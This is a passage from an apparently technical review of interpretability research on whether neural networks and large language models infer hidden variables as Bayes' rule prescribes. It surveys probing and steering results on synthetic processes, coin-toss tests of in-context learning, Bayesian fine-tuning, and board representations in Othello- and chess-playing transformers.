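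The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that the five beliefs were no longer independent. If one part of a token is very surprising, the whole token is probably noise, so an observer should give less weight to the other four parts too. Separate beliefs cannot capture this. The networks nevertheless settled on about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When the noise was frequent, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better. Training therefore seems to favour separate beliefs at first, even when they are less accurate. A larger network short of space might hold many approximate posteriors that ignore how the variables are related.

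These experiments have the same weakness as Mess3. Each of the five beliefs corresponds exactly to a prediction about one part of the next token, so the results are about how the network arranges its predictions and can't show that it stores anything more.

### Exact inference in "wind tunnels"

A network's beliefs could have the right general shape but the wrong probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measures how closely the outputs of small networks match the exact answer. It calls its tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the correct posterior is known and there are far too many cases to memorize.

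In one task, each sequence has its own pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The sequence reveals the pairs one at a time, and the network has to predict the output for each new input. An ideal observer rules out the outputs that have already appeared and gives the rest equal probabilities. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, so the entropy of the prediction is 2 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the ideal entropy on average. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, too many to memorize, so the transformer must have learned the method of elimination.

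Another task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a new model, and a header encodes that model's probabilities. The transformer trained on sequences of 20 steps, where its average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits. On longer sequences the error rose gradually, to 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. Because the error didn't jump after step 20, the network seems to have learned an update it can keep repeating. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version with no attention in the top two layers. Its error was still small at 20 steps, at 0.0016 bits, but rose to 1.79 bits at 50.

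The best of these figures depends on the training set-up. When comparing kinds of network, Agarwal and colleagues used another transformer of about the same size, and its error on the hidden Markov models was 0.049 bits. Mamba, a newer design that carries a compressed state forward from token to token, had a lower error of 0.024 bits. An LSTM had an error of 0.41 bits, no better than a plain network with neither attention nor memory. So a transformer can do near-exact inference, but it isn't guaranteed to, and other designs can do it too.

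Because the header supplies the probabilities, this task tests whether the network can infer the hidden state but, unlike Mess3, doesn't require it to discover the process. The paper also describes the prediction target inconsistently, as the next symbol in one passage and the hidden state in another. If the target was the hidden state, training taught the network the posterior directly, and its success is little evidence of what next-token prediction produces.

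Agarwal and colleagues use "Bayesian" to describe the network's outputs, but they also looked inside it. In the pairing task, the outputs of attention came to lie along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the correct posterior. The curve could represent how uncertain an observer should be, but it could equally well be a count of the pairs that have already appeared, because for a new input the entropy depends only on that number. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) removed a similar entropy direction from a pretrained language model, and its Bayesian-like behaviour did not degrade in proportion.

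### A variable planted in ordinary text

In all these experiments, the hidden process determines everything about the string. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) instead hides a variable in text that otherwise looks like English. Jerpelea generated the text with Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and steered the model at every token along one of eight directions, each corresponding to a feature it already had. The features were unrelated to one another, and Jerpelea preferred ones that are hard to notice in the text.

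The hidden variable's states were the eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token the variable kept its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state, so it stayed in a state for 20 tokens on average. Steering normally leaves traces in the stored vectors that later tokens attend to, so at every step Jerpelea rebuilt those vectors without steering. Each new token then depended only on the visible text and the current state, which made it possible to calculate the exact posterior.

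The ideal observer in this experiment knows the ring's transition probabilities and the probability that Gemma would give each token under each of the eight steerings. Even so, its best guess of the state is right only 76.2 percent of the time. A single token provides enough evidence to raise the odds of the true state by only about 5 to 10 percent.

Jerpelea then trained a "student" transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on 400,000 of these documents. The student had no access to Gemma or the hidden states. A linear probe on its residual stream predicted the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The probe's most probable state was correct for 57.7 percent of tokens, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing and the ceiling of 76.2 percent. The match is much rougher than in Mess3, but here the signal was faint and mixed with everything else that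 varies in English text.

Most of the first student's probe score requires only recognizing the current steering from recent words, without having learned how the variable moves. Jerpelea trained a control student on text with the same eight steerings and the same average time in each state, but each switch went to any of the other seven states with equal probability, so there was no ring to learn. On the ring documents, this student had an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52 percent. At most, the first student's remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of which states follow which.

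The control student may well track a posterior too, based on the transition rule in its own training text. Since a state usually lasts many tokens, the two rules lead to similar beliefs most of the time. They differ mainly after a switch, when knowing the ring narrows the possibilities from seven to two. To check this explanation, Jerpelea repeated the comparison using only the tokens before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. The difference between the students disappeared. A third student, trained on unsteered text from Gemma, had a low R² throughout.

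Jerpelea also asked whether the student represented the eight states themselves as a ring. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order when plotted along their two main dimensions. But the previous state is always a neighbour on the ring, so traces of it in the activations could alone produce this pattern. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch, the plot no longer showed a ring.

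A search of all the dimensions still found a fainter ring. A circle with the states in their true order accounted for 38 percent of the variation among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. For the other two students, the true order ranked near the middle. The first student had therefore learned something about the order of the states that short-term memory can't explain. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring or the posterior, so it is unclear whether the student uses either. The experiment also covers only one teacher, one set of features and one ring.

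### The ideal observer's belief and the network's own

Shai and colleagues describe what their networks learn as the "meta-dynamics of belief updating", meaning the way an observer's beliefs change from token to token. A network can follow that pattern without a self-model, though the phrase may suggest one. The weather website can likewise revise its forecast without a model of itself.

The probes for belief states could not have detected the difference. Their target was the belief of an ideal observer, which the researchers calculated from the tokens without reference to the network. In Mess3 the network's own belief is almost identical to the ideal one, so a probe cannot distinguish a representation of "c has probability 0.85" from one of "I give c a probability of 0.85". Jerpelea's student would be a better test, because it falls well short of the ideal observer. If it represented its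 own uncertainty, that representation would have to follow its own errors and doubts where they differ from the ideal observer's. Jerpelea did not look for such a representation. These networks encode a posterior, but there is no evidence yet that they represent it as their own.

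## Do large language models infer hidden variables as Bayes' rule prescribes?

To test whether large language models follow Bayes' rule, researchers put the outcomes of a simple random process, such as a series of coin tosses, in the prompt. They must choose a prior before they can calculate the posterior. A small transformer trained on Mess3 learns its prior from Mess3, but a large language model learns assumptions about coins and numbers from human text, and these may differ from the researchers' assumptions.

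### Learning a bell curve from examples

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of numbers beginning, for example, "533,460,689,432". They drew each number at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rounded it to a whole number between 0 and 999. The hidden variables were the curve's mean and standard deviation. Llama has a separate token for every number in this range, so its next-token probabilities give a full forecast of the next number.

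The model's forecast was nearly flat at first and matched the true curve after about 100 numbers. The curve's standard deviation was 100, so 100 numbers are too few to reveal its shape and will leave out most of the numbers in its range. Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model has a prior in favour of normal distributions. But they also cite earlier work in which models seemed to smooth out each observed number and add up the results, which gives a smooth forecast without assuming a bell curve.

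When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed fixed, the residual stream activations lay along a smooth, bent curve in order of the mean. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 produced another such curve. Together, the mean and standard deviation specify positions on a curved surface. Activations in other Llama models and two other model families formed similar shapes. A linear probe distinguished nine means with 87 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99 percent in the last.

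Sarfati and colleagues describe these shapes as the geometry of the model's posterior, but a forecast of the next number is not a posterior over the mean. After 100 numbers, an observer's posterior over the mean has a standard deviation of about 10. The forecast's standard deviation is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5, compared with 100 for an observer who knows the mean exactly. A model that stored only its best estimates of the two variables would give almost the same forecast. Both estimates can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so they are not emergent in Li and colleagues' sense. The experiment is good evidence that the model encodes the parameters of the distribution, but not that it encodes its uncertainty about them.

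### When the source changes

In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution with a mean of 300, and the rest from one with a mean of 700. The mean of Llama's forecast soon moved to 700. The forecast's spread widened after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value.

Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from a single normal distribution. After n₁ numbers from the old source and n₂ from the new one, that observer's forecast has approximately:

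mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

standard deviation = √[100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²]

After 300 numbers from the new source, the mean is still only 392 and the standard deviation is 196. Llama adapted much faster, and Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it does not behave like an ideal Bayesian observer "under standard assumptions".

The important assumption here is that the source never changes. An observer who allowed for changes, as in the weather log, would soon notice that numbers around 700 are four standard deviations from the old mean, and would give the old numbers little weight. The observer's forecast would also widen while both sources remained possible. Llama's fast adaptation is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule. When the source switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster at the later switches, like an observer who was learning that the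 source changes.

The slow recovery of the spread is harder to explain this way. Fifty numbers are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10 percent, so an observer who had discarded the old numbers should have adjusted faster than Llama did. Sarfati and colleagues did not compare Llama with an observer who expects changes, so we can't tell from the experiment how close Llama's updating is to Bayesian.

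### Why straight-line steering distorts the belief

The curved shapes complicate steering. To move a forecast from a mean of 300 to one of 500, a researcher would normally subtract the average vector for 300 from the average vector for 700 and add half the difference. This assumes that the vector for 500 lies halfway along the straight line between the other two. When the vectors lie on a curve, the midpoint of that line is off the curve, just as the midpoint of a straight tunnel between two distant cities is deep below the Earth's surface.

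When Sarfati and colleagues steered along the straight line, the mean of the forecast reached 500, but the spread, which they had not meant to change, became much too large. When they fitted a curve through the average vectors and moved the activations along it, the spread stayed close to 100. Steering with probe directions caused the same distortion, and a curved version of that method worked only for means between about 300 and 500.

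These edits were to the last layer, where a change acts almost directly on the output, so they show how the model encodes its forecast but not how earlier layers compute it. Given these results, a messy outcome from straight-line steering is weak evidence that a belief is absent.

### An axis of uncertainty in larger models

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal and colleagues looked for the geometry of their small "wind tunnel" networks in open models from six families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. They recorded the vectors that the last attention layer can pass on at the end of a prompt, and measured the share of their variation that lay in the two main directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share was 51 percent for prompts on mixed topics and 74 percent for mathematics alone. In Pythia-410M, it was almost 100 percent for both. The paper's figures are not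 always consistent. For Phi-2 on mixed topics, it gives 61 percent in one place and 34 percent in another.

Variation along a few directions may be unrelated to uncertainty, so a second experiment used prompts for which the posterior can be calculated. Each prompt had up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. In four of five models, the position along the main direction correlated with the entropy of the posterior, at about 0.65 to 0.80 (ignoring the arbitrary sign). In the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention uses compressed information, the correlation was 0.03. The entropy of the models' own predictions differed from that of the posterior by 0.23 to 0.59 bits on average. These errors are large, since a choice between two labels has at most 1 bit of entropy.

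A control experiment complicates the Bayesian interpretation. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels within each prompt, the models no longer moved steadily along the axis as examples accumulated. They take this as confirmation because, they say, shuffled labels carry no evidence. But their posterior depends only on the number of positive labels, which shuffling doesn't change. The models may have been responding to whether the labels fitted the words, which is sensible but isn't the inference the formula describes.

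Agarwal and colleagues removed the entropy direction mentioned earlier from Pythia-410M. Even when they removed it from five layers at once, so that its correlation with the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, the measures of how well the predictions matched the posterior changed by less than 1 percent. They conclude that the direction is a trace of the inference and not the means by which the model carries it out. They also say they "do not claim that LLMs compute true Bayesian posteriors for natural language". Their evidence is that some models have an internal quantity that rises and falls with uncertainty.

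### The martingale test

It is possible to test a model's behaviour without knowing its prior. For tosses of an unchanging coin, Bayes' rule implies the martingale property: today's prediction must equal the average of tomorrow's predictions, weighted by how likely each is. After three heads in four tosses, an observer with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average is:

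2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

If an observer expects the next toss to make them more confident of heads, whether it lands heads or tails, they should already be more confident.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by having models continue a sequence of coin tosses. They supplied 50 tosses, generated many continuations and checked whether the average frequency of heads stayed the same throughout. If it drifts, the model has in effect learned something from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

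Falck and colleagues tested models from GPT-3 and Llama 2 up to GPT-4. In continuations of 25 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, though GPT-4 often did not. In continuations of 100 tosses, models failed more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented medical records that listed whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. They conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. A review, *Everything Is Prediction*, says more mildly that language models only partially pass.

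Long continuations are a harsh test, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each toss, it will go wrong at least once in 22 percent of 25-toss continuations and in 63 percent of 100-toss ones. Passing also proves little, because a program that always gives heads a probability of one half has the martingale property but never learns anything. Falck and colleagues therefore also measured how much the continuations varied, as an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the coin. This uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as the number of observed tosses grows. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate.

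The test also assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. In the weather log, after a first "wet", the probability of "wet" is 0.644 for the second day and 0.615 for the third, because the pressure may change between days. An observer who thought a coin's bias might change in the same way between flips would fail the test even if every update followed Bayes' rule. The failures are therefore strong evidence that the models don't treat the data as independent draws from a fixed source, but weaker evidence that they don't update by Bayes' rule at all.

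### How long a coin toss counts

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied what language models assume about a coin's bias. With no tosses in the prompt, every model they tested favoured heads, across 50 wordings of the question. Models without instruction tuning (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions) typically gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Example tosses in the prompt worked better. Three tosses brought predictions much closer to the true bias, but even 100 did not make them match it.

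To study updating, Gupta and colleagues used 100 tosses in which the probability of heads dropped from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. An observer who simply counted heads and tails did not match the models' predictions. A better match was an observer who multiplies both tallies by a number γ before adding each new toss, so that older tosses gradually lose their influence:

heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the toss is heads

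tails ← γ × tails + 1 if the toss is tails

With γ = 1 this is ordinary counting. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. In a long sequence, the latest toss has a share 1 − γ of the total weight, which is 9 percent for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, 12 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 53 percent for the instruction-tuned version of Llama and 69 percent for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. If all 100 tosses in a sequence had equal weight, the latest would have about 1 percent of the total.

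Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most errors come from poor priors. The fitted values support this better for some models than for others. Some forgetting was reasonable because the coin did change, but one change in 100 tosses doesn't justify giving most of the weight to the last toss. Doing so is closer to repeating the latest result than to estimating a bias. Gupta and colleagues say they are describing the models' predictions, not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

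*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, July 2026) found that larger models make different errors from smaller ones. It gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, one toss per turn of a conversation. All the models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' predictions often came near 0 or 1 when the correct answer was well short of that. Some of the smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when the same tosses arrived all at once, which should make no difference under Bayes' rule.

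Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models use what they infer. A model saw a user's ratings of up to 50 films, inferred which of four types the user was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but their predictions did not reliably improve. Predictions sometimes improved when a model was asked to assume the type it had inferred, so the models had evidently inferred something about the user that they did not fully apply without being asked to. The models also fell short of the ideal observer partly because they received only each type's average ratings, while the ideal observer had the full distributions.

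None of these coin studies covers a current frontier model. Gupta and colleagues explain that their method needs the model's token probabilities, which are not available for closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Asking such a model to state the probability in its answer would be a different test, because a model that can reason in writing could simply apply the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2).

### What inconsistency costs

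Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the strict tests, but ask how much the failures matter for prediction. A Bayesian observer of a fixed coin gives the same prediction whatever order the tosses came in, while language models often do not. Chlon and colleagues measure the cost of this in log loss, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian prediction. They prove that the average cost of using a single order is the sum of two parts:

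average cost = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of sensitivity to order

Neither part can be negative. Suppose that the correct probability of heads is 0.6, and that a model says 0.5 for one order of the tosses and 0.7 for another. The average of the two predictions is correct, so its excess loss is zero. But using only one of the orders adds about 0.03 bits of loss per toss on average, all of it due to the model's sensitivity to order. In this sense a model can be Bayesian in expectation over the orders without being Bayesian on any particular prompt.

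Chlon and colleagues then measured the total excess loss in Qwen2.5 models given 256 examples, after mixing each prediction with 1 percent of a uniform distribution to rule out extreme losses. For sequences of two symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per prediction in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 in the 14-billion-parameter one. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average with two symbols.

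After 256 examples, however, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer as Bayes' rule, so small samples are more informative. After a single head, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequency of heads, which is 100 percent. This rules out the possibility that the models simply report the raw frequency, but not that they count heads and tosses and apply the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of heads and n is the number of tosses.

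### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Further training might make models follow Bayes' rule more closely. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the model picks one of three flights, then learns which one the user prefers. The hidden variables are the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

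As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues trained the model on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including those that turned out to be wrong, rather than on the flights that users actually chose. This may help because the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, whereas the user's choice in an early round depends on facts about the user that nobody could yet know. They report that what the model learned carries over to new domains.

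Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what this training changes inside Gemma-2 9B. The version trained on the Bayesian program matched the program's recommendations 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on the right answers and near the chance level of one third for the original model. Probes could read the program's beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both trained versions, but more accurately from the one trained on the program.

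Tsvilodub and colleagues then mixed the average activations for a strong preference into the residual stream and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on the program scored 0.77 on this test. The other version scored 0.52, close to chance, even though the probes had found beliefs in it too. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Changing a single position in a single layer did nothing, so the edit had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers.

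Another analysis fed the beliefs decoded by the probes into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the version trained on the program, this gave 86 percent agreement, hardly more than the model achieved by itself. The model therefore chooses about as well as its decoded beliefs allow, and most of its errors come from those beliefs. It also doesn't seem to update them one round at a time, as the filtering equation would. Agreement dropped to 56 percent when attention could only carry information forward from round to round, and to 68 percent when the model had to gather all the evidence in one step. Both drops are large, so neither restriction describes the mechanism well. The paper concludes that the trained model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

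A Bayesian observer can also work out which question would be most informative. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, did this poorly without special training. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), it had to identify a hidden circuit by asking questions, and it chose the most informative question 30 percent of the time. In a similar game about a user's taste in films, it did so 0.2 percent of the time and opened 38 percent of the games with the same pair of films.

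### Which senses of "Bayesian" survive

Large language models infer hidden variables approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes. With enough examples of a simple process, their predictions move toward the Bayesian answer and often end up close to it. There is also good evidence that some models encode the parameters they infer, such as the mean of a distribution or a user's preferences. In the flight task, interventions show that a model can use what it encodes, though only after training designed to produce Bayesian behaviour. There is much less evidence that a model trained only on human text encodes a whole posterior, including the uncertainty in those parameters.

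The models tested so far do not update exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Almost any prediction is correct under some prior, so researchers could make each model's predictions fit the rule by attributing unusual assumptions to it, such as that a coin may change at any moment. This explanation is testable only if they fix the assumptions on one set of prompts and then predict the model's behaviour on others. It also fails to explain why the same tosses lead to different predictions when they are given in one message instead of a hundred.

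## Do models trained only on game moves build a model of the board?

In the experiments on coins and number lists, the hidden variable was one or two numbers. A board game has a much richer hidden state, the position of every piece. A list of moves doesn't include these positions, but researchers can calculate them exactly from the moves and compare them with what they find inside a network.

The best-studied case is Othello, which Rofin and colleagues also used. One player has black discs and the other has white. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far from the new disc.

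In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and it represents each token with 512 numbers at every layer. Each token names the square where a disc lands, such as "E3". The input doesn't indicate that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that two players alternate.

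After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorized games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with just one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate on unseen games was 0.02 percent.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li, Hopkins and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for probes on an untrained network. More powerful probes, each a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7 percent. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains that this was unconvincing because such a probe might work out the board itself from a record of the moves. However, the same kind of probe got about 26 percent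 of squares wrong on the untrained network.

Nanda solved the puzzle in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and t is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the network represents ownership, m = c × t. A linear probe for colour would have to compute m × t, but it can only take a weighted sum, which can't multiply two variables.

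Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game gives 62 percent. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

Only part of this board counts as "learned" under the definition of a world model given earlier. A square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared, so a simple sum over the input can show which of these squares are occupied. The network encodes occupancy almost perfectly after its first attention step. Ownership does count as learned, because it depends on which discs each move trapped, and a simple sum can't show that.

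### Changing one disc

The opening of a game shows what an intervention on the board should do. Suppose black opens with E3. Black now has discs on D4, E3, E4 and E5, and white has one on D5. White can play D3, F3 or F5, each of which traps a black disc between the new white disc and the one on D5.

To turn the disc on D4 white, a researcher takes w, the probe's "mine" direction for D4, and adds it to the residual stream x at the last position:

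x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The input is still "E3". If the network uses the board it represents, its predictions should now fit a board with white discs on D4 and D5. D3 should disappear from the predicted moves, because it no longer traps a black disc. F3 and F5 should remain, and F2, F4 and F6 should appear, because each traps a black disc against D4. No real game can reach this board, since black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white, so the network could not have memorized which moves follow from it.

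Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind in 1,000 positions, adding the vector at several layers because editing too few often fails. They counted an error whenever the network predicted an illegal move or missed a legal one. After they changed a disc's owner, the network averaged 0.10 errors per position, judged against the edited board. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.72. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a more complicated method, including an average of 0.06 errors on boards that no legal game can reach. These results satisfy the "causal" condition for a world model.

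The probe directions also have a shared structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe from one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a matrix that links the two sets to the network's activations. This probe was 99 percent accurate with little more than half as many parameters as the separate linear probes, and their directions could largely be recovered from it. The vectors for the squares also formed a surface that follows the board's rows and columns, so the network had picked up some of the board's geometry from the order of moves alone.

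### Chess and the strength of the players

Human games, unlike random ones, contain information about the players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time, in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger transformer, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

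Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent in an untrained network. Karvonen then erased the piece the model was about to move from the model's representation of the board, by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92 percent. It also made the model's representation of other pieces less distinct.

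The model also estimated how good the players were. A probe distinguished players with Elo chess ratings below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent in an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong players to get a "skill vector".

Adding this vector made the model play better in games that began with 20 random moves. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, its score rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent, counting draws as half a win. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the score only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but subtracting it reduced the score to 11.9 percent. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves look like weak play, so the model predicts weak moves afterwards. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of such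 games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

The model could therefore play better than it did, but it was trained to predict what these players would do. This is a small, measurable case of a predictor inferring something about the writer as well as the world. The probe only separated two widely spaced skill groups, so it doesn't show that the model represents a full probability distribution over skill levels given the moves.

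### A board made of many small rules

Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move for a whole game, as a programmer normally would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. In a 2024 blog post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that it combines many local rules instead. As Mitchell recounts, one neuron represents the rule that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "yours". Such rules are sometimes wrong and may contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board.

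In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts how active the neuron will be from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

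To test these rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. They then compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move lost at least 99 percent of its probability in 7.7 percent of positions with the pattern and 0.8 percent of the others. This shows that the neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe. But the move usually kept more than 1 percent of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute too.

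These layer-5 rules are weak evidence against a board model, because they take the board as input. Any ordinary Othello program would also check for an empty square beside a trapped line. The stronger evidence for the local-rules account comes from earlier neurons that help build the board, like the one for A4. But local rules may be only part of how the model builds the board. *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, another blog post, found that most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and suggests that these heads copy the colours of discs forward from earlier positions.

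The network also has shortcuts that bypass the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Yet editing the board in this part of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network evidently uses both the shortcuts and the board. Rofin and colleagues found that the model represents squares more weakly when they don't affect the next move, which may also explain why it does poorly on tests that compare different boards with the same legal moves.

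The two accounts are therefore compatible if a world model is a representation of the board that the network uses, because Lin and colleagues describe how the network computes that representation. They conflict if a world model must also be compact and easy to adapt. Mitchell compares the network's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by accumulating special cases, and doubts that the rules would carry over to a 10 × 10 board.

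### Two games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested how abstract the board representation is by training a network on more than one game. Their transformers were about the same size as Othello-GPT, and each mixed network saw equal numbers of games of two kinds. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour.
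- In DelFlank, trapped discs leave the board, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
- Iago has the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens, so that "E3" might refer to some other square.

Every mixed network predicted both of its games almost perfectly and represented their boards in largely the same way. When Chawla and colleagues edited a network's representation of a variant's board using probes trained on ordinary Othello, the edits worked nearly as well as those using the variant's own probes. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) in the early and late layers.

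For Iago, the similarity was 0.03, no better than chance, but it rose to 0.98 after a single rotation in each layer. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to partly align even random vectors, so the 0.98 should be compared with the 0.68 that Chawla and colleagues obtained for randomized probes.

In a further test, the researchers used the same rotation for every layer. They ran the network on an ordinary game, rotated its activations partway through, and compared its predictions with the legal moves in the scrambled version. The predictions matched almost perfectly wherever they applied the rotation, except at the last layer. Without the rotation, the predictions were worse than uniform guessing. The network had therefore learned a board structure that doesn't depend on the names of the squares.

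Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip are a harder case because the same opening can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The game is now hidden as well as the position, so the optimal prediction averages over the two games.

Suppose the two games are equally likely, and there are eight legal moves in ordinary Othello and ten in NoMidFlip, all equally likely within each game. A move that is legal in both should have a probability of 0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125. One that is legal only in ordinary Othello should have a probability of 0.5/8 = 0.0625. Seeing a move that is legal in both games is slight evidence for ordinary Othello, because the move had fewer alternatives there. It raises the probability of ordinary Othello from 0.5 to 0.0625/0.1125, or about 0.56.

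The network trained on these two games kept both boards in its activations, though as a game went on, its NoMidFlip board became less accurate on the squares where the two boards differed. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could read the Bayesian probability of each game with about 90 percent accuracy. In the first four layers, the probe did no better than one given only the raw moves.

Chawla and colleagues found that the small neural network in layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on. In ambiguous positions, the model gave moves legal only in ordinary Othello 48 percent of the probability it assigned to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering this pathway one way raised that share to 68 percent, and the other way reduced it to 1 percent. Steering a different head in layer 5 made no difference.

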